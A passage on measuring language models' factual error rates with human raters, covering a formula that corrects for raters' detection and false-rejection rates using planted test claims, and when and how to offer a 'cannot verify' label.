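Suppose raters mark 20% of the claims from each of two models as false, and wrongly reject 10% of the true claims from each. If they catch 60% of the first model's false claims but only 40% of the second's, because the second model sounds more confident, then the true error rate is 20% for the first model and 33% for the second.

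An evaluator can estimate d and f by hiding claims with known answers among the real ones. *DeepFact* used this method with its specialists. The researchers altered some sentences to introduce errors like those that models really make, and selected others that they had confirmed against a cited source. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the true error rate:

e = (share marked false − f) / (d − f)

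For the second model, this is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10), or 33%. If the errors planted in the test claims are easier to spot than real ones, d will be too high and the model will look more accurate than it is. The evaluator needs test claims in each model's style, because tone can affect how many errors raters catch.

### When to offer "cannot verify"

Raters need a "cannot verify" option when they have to find the evidence themselves, because a search can fail even if the claim is true. Without it, a rater who finds nothing about freezers and shoe bacteria has to guess, probably based on the tone of the response. The option is less necessary when the evaluator supplies a source and asks only whether that source supports the claim, since raters can choose "not supported" if the source doesn't address the claim.

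When a rater searches but can't verify a claim, the label should record why. Jain and colleagues let raters mark a sentence as unsupported or disputed based on the evidence, or choose "Can't confidently assess" if they are unsure of their own judgment. An unsupported claim may be a fault in the response, but a rater may lack confidence even when the response has no fault.

In their analysis, Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer and grouped unsupported and disputed sentences with inaccurate ones. That works for testing raters against known verdicts, but when evaluating models it would have the same drawback as counting unsure labels as rejections.

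Raters could also choose "cannot verify" to avoid searching. Asking for a link or quotation with every "true" or "false" would make this worse, because "cannot verify" would become the quickest answer. An evaluator can discourage this by asking raters to list the searches they tried and by including some claims that the evaluator knows a short search can settle.
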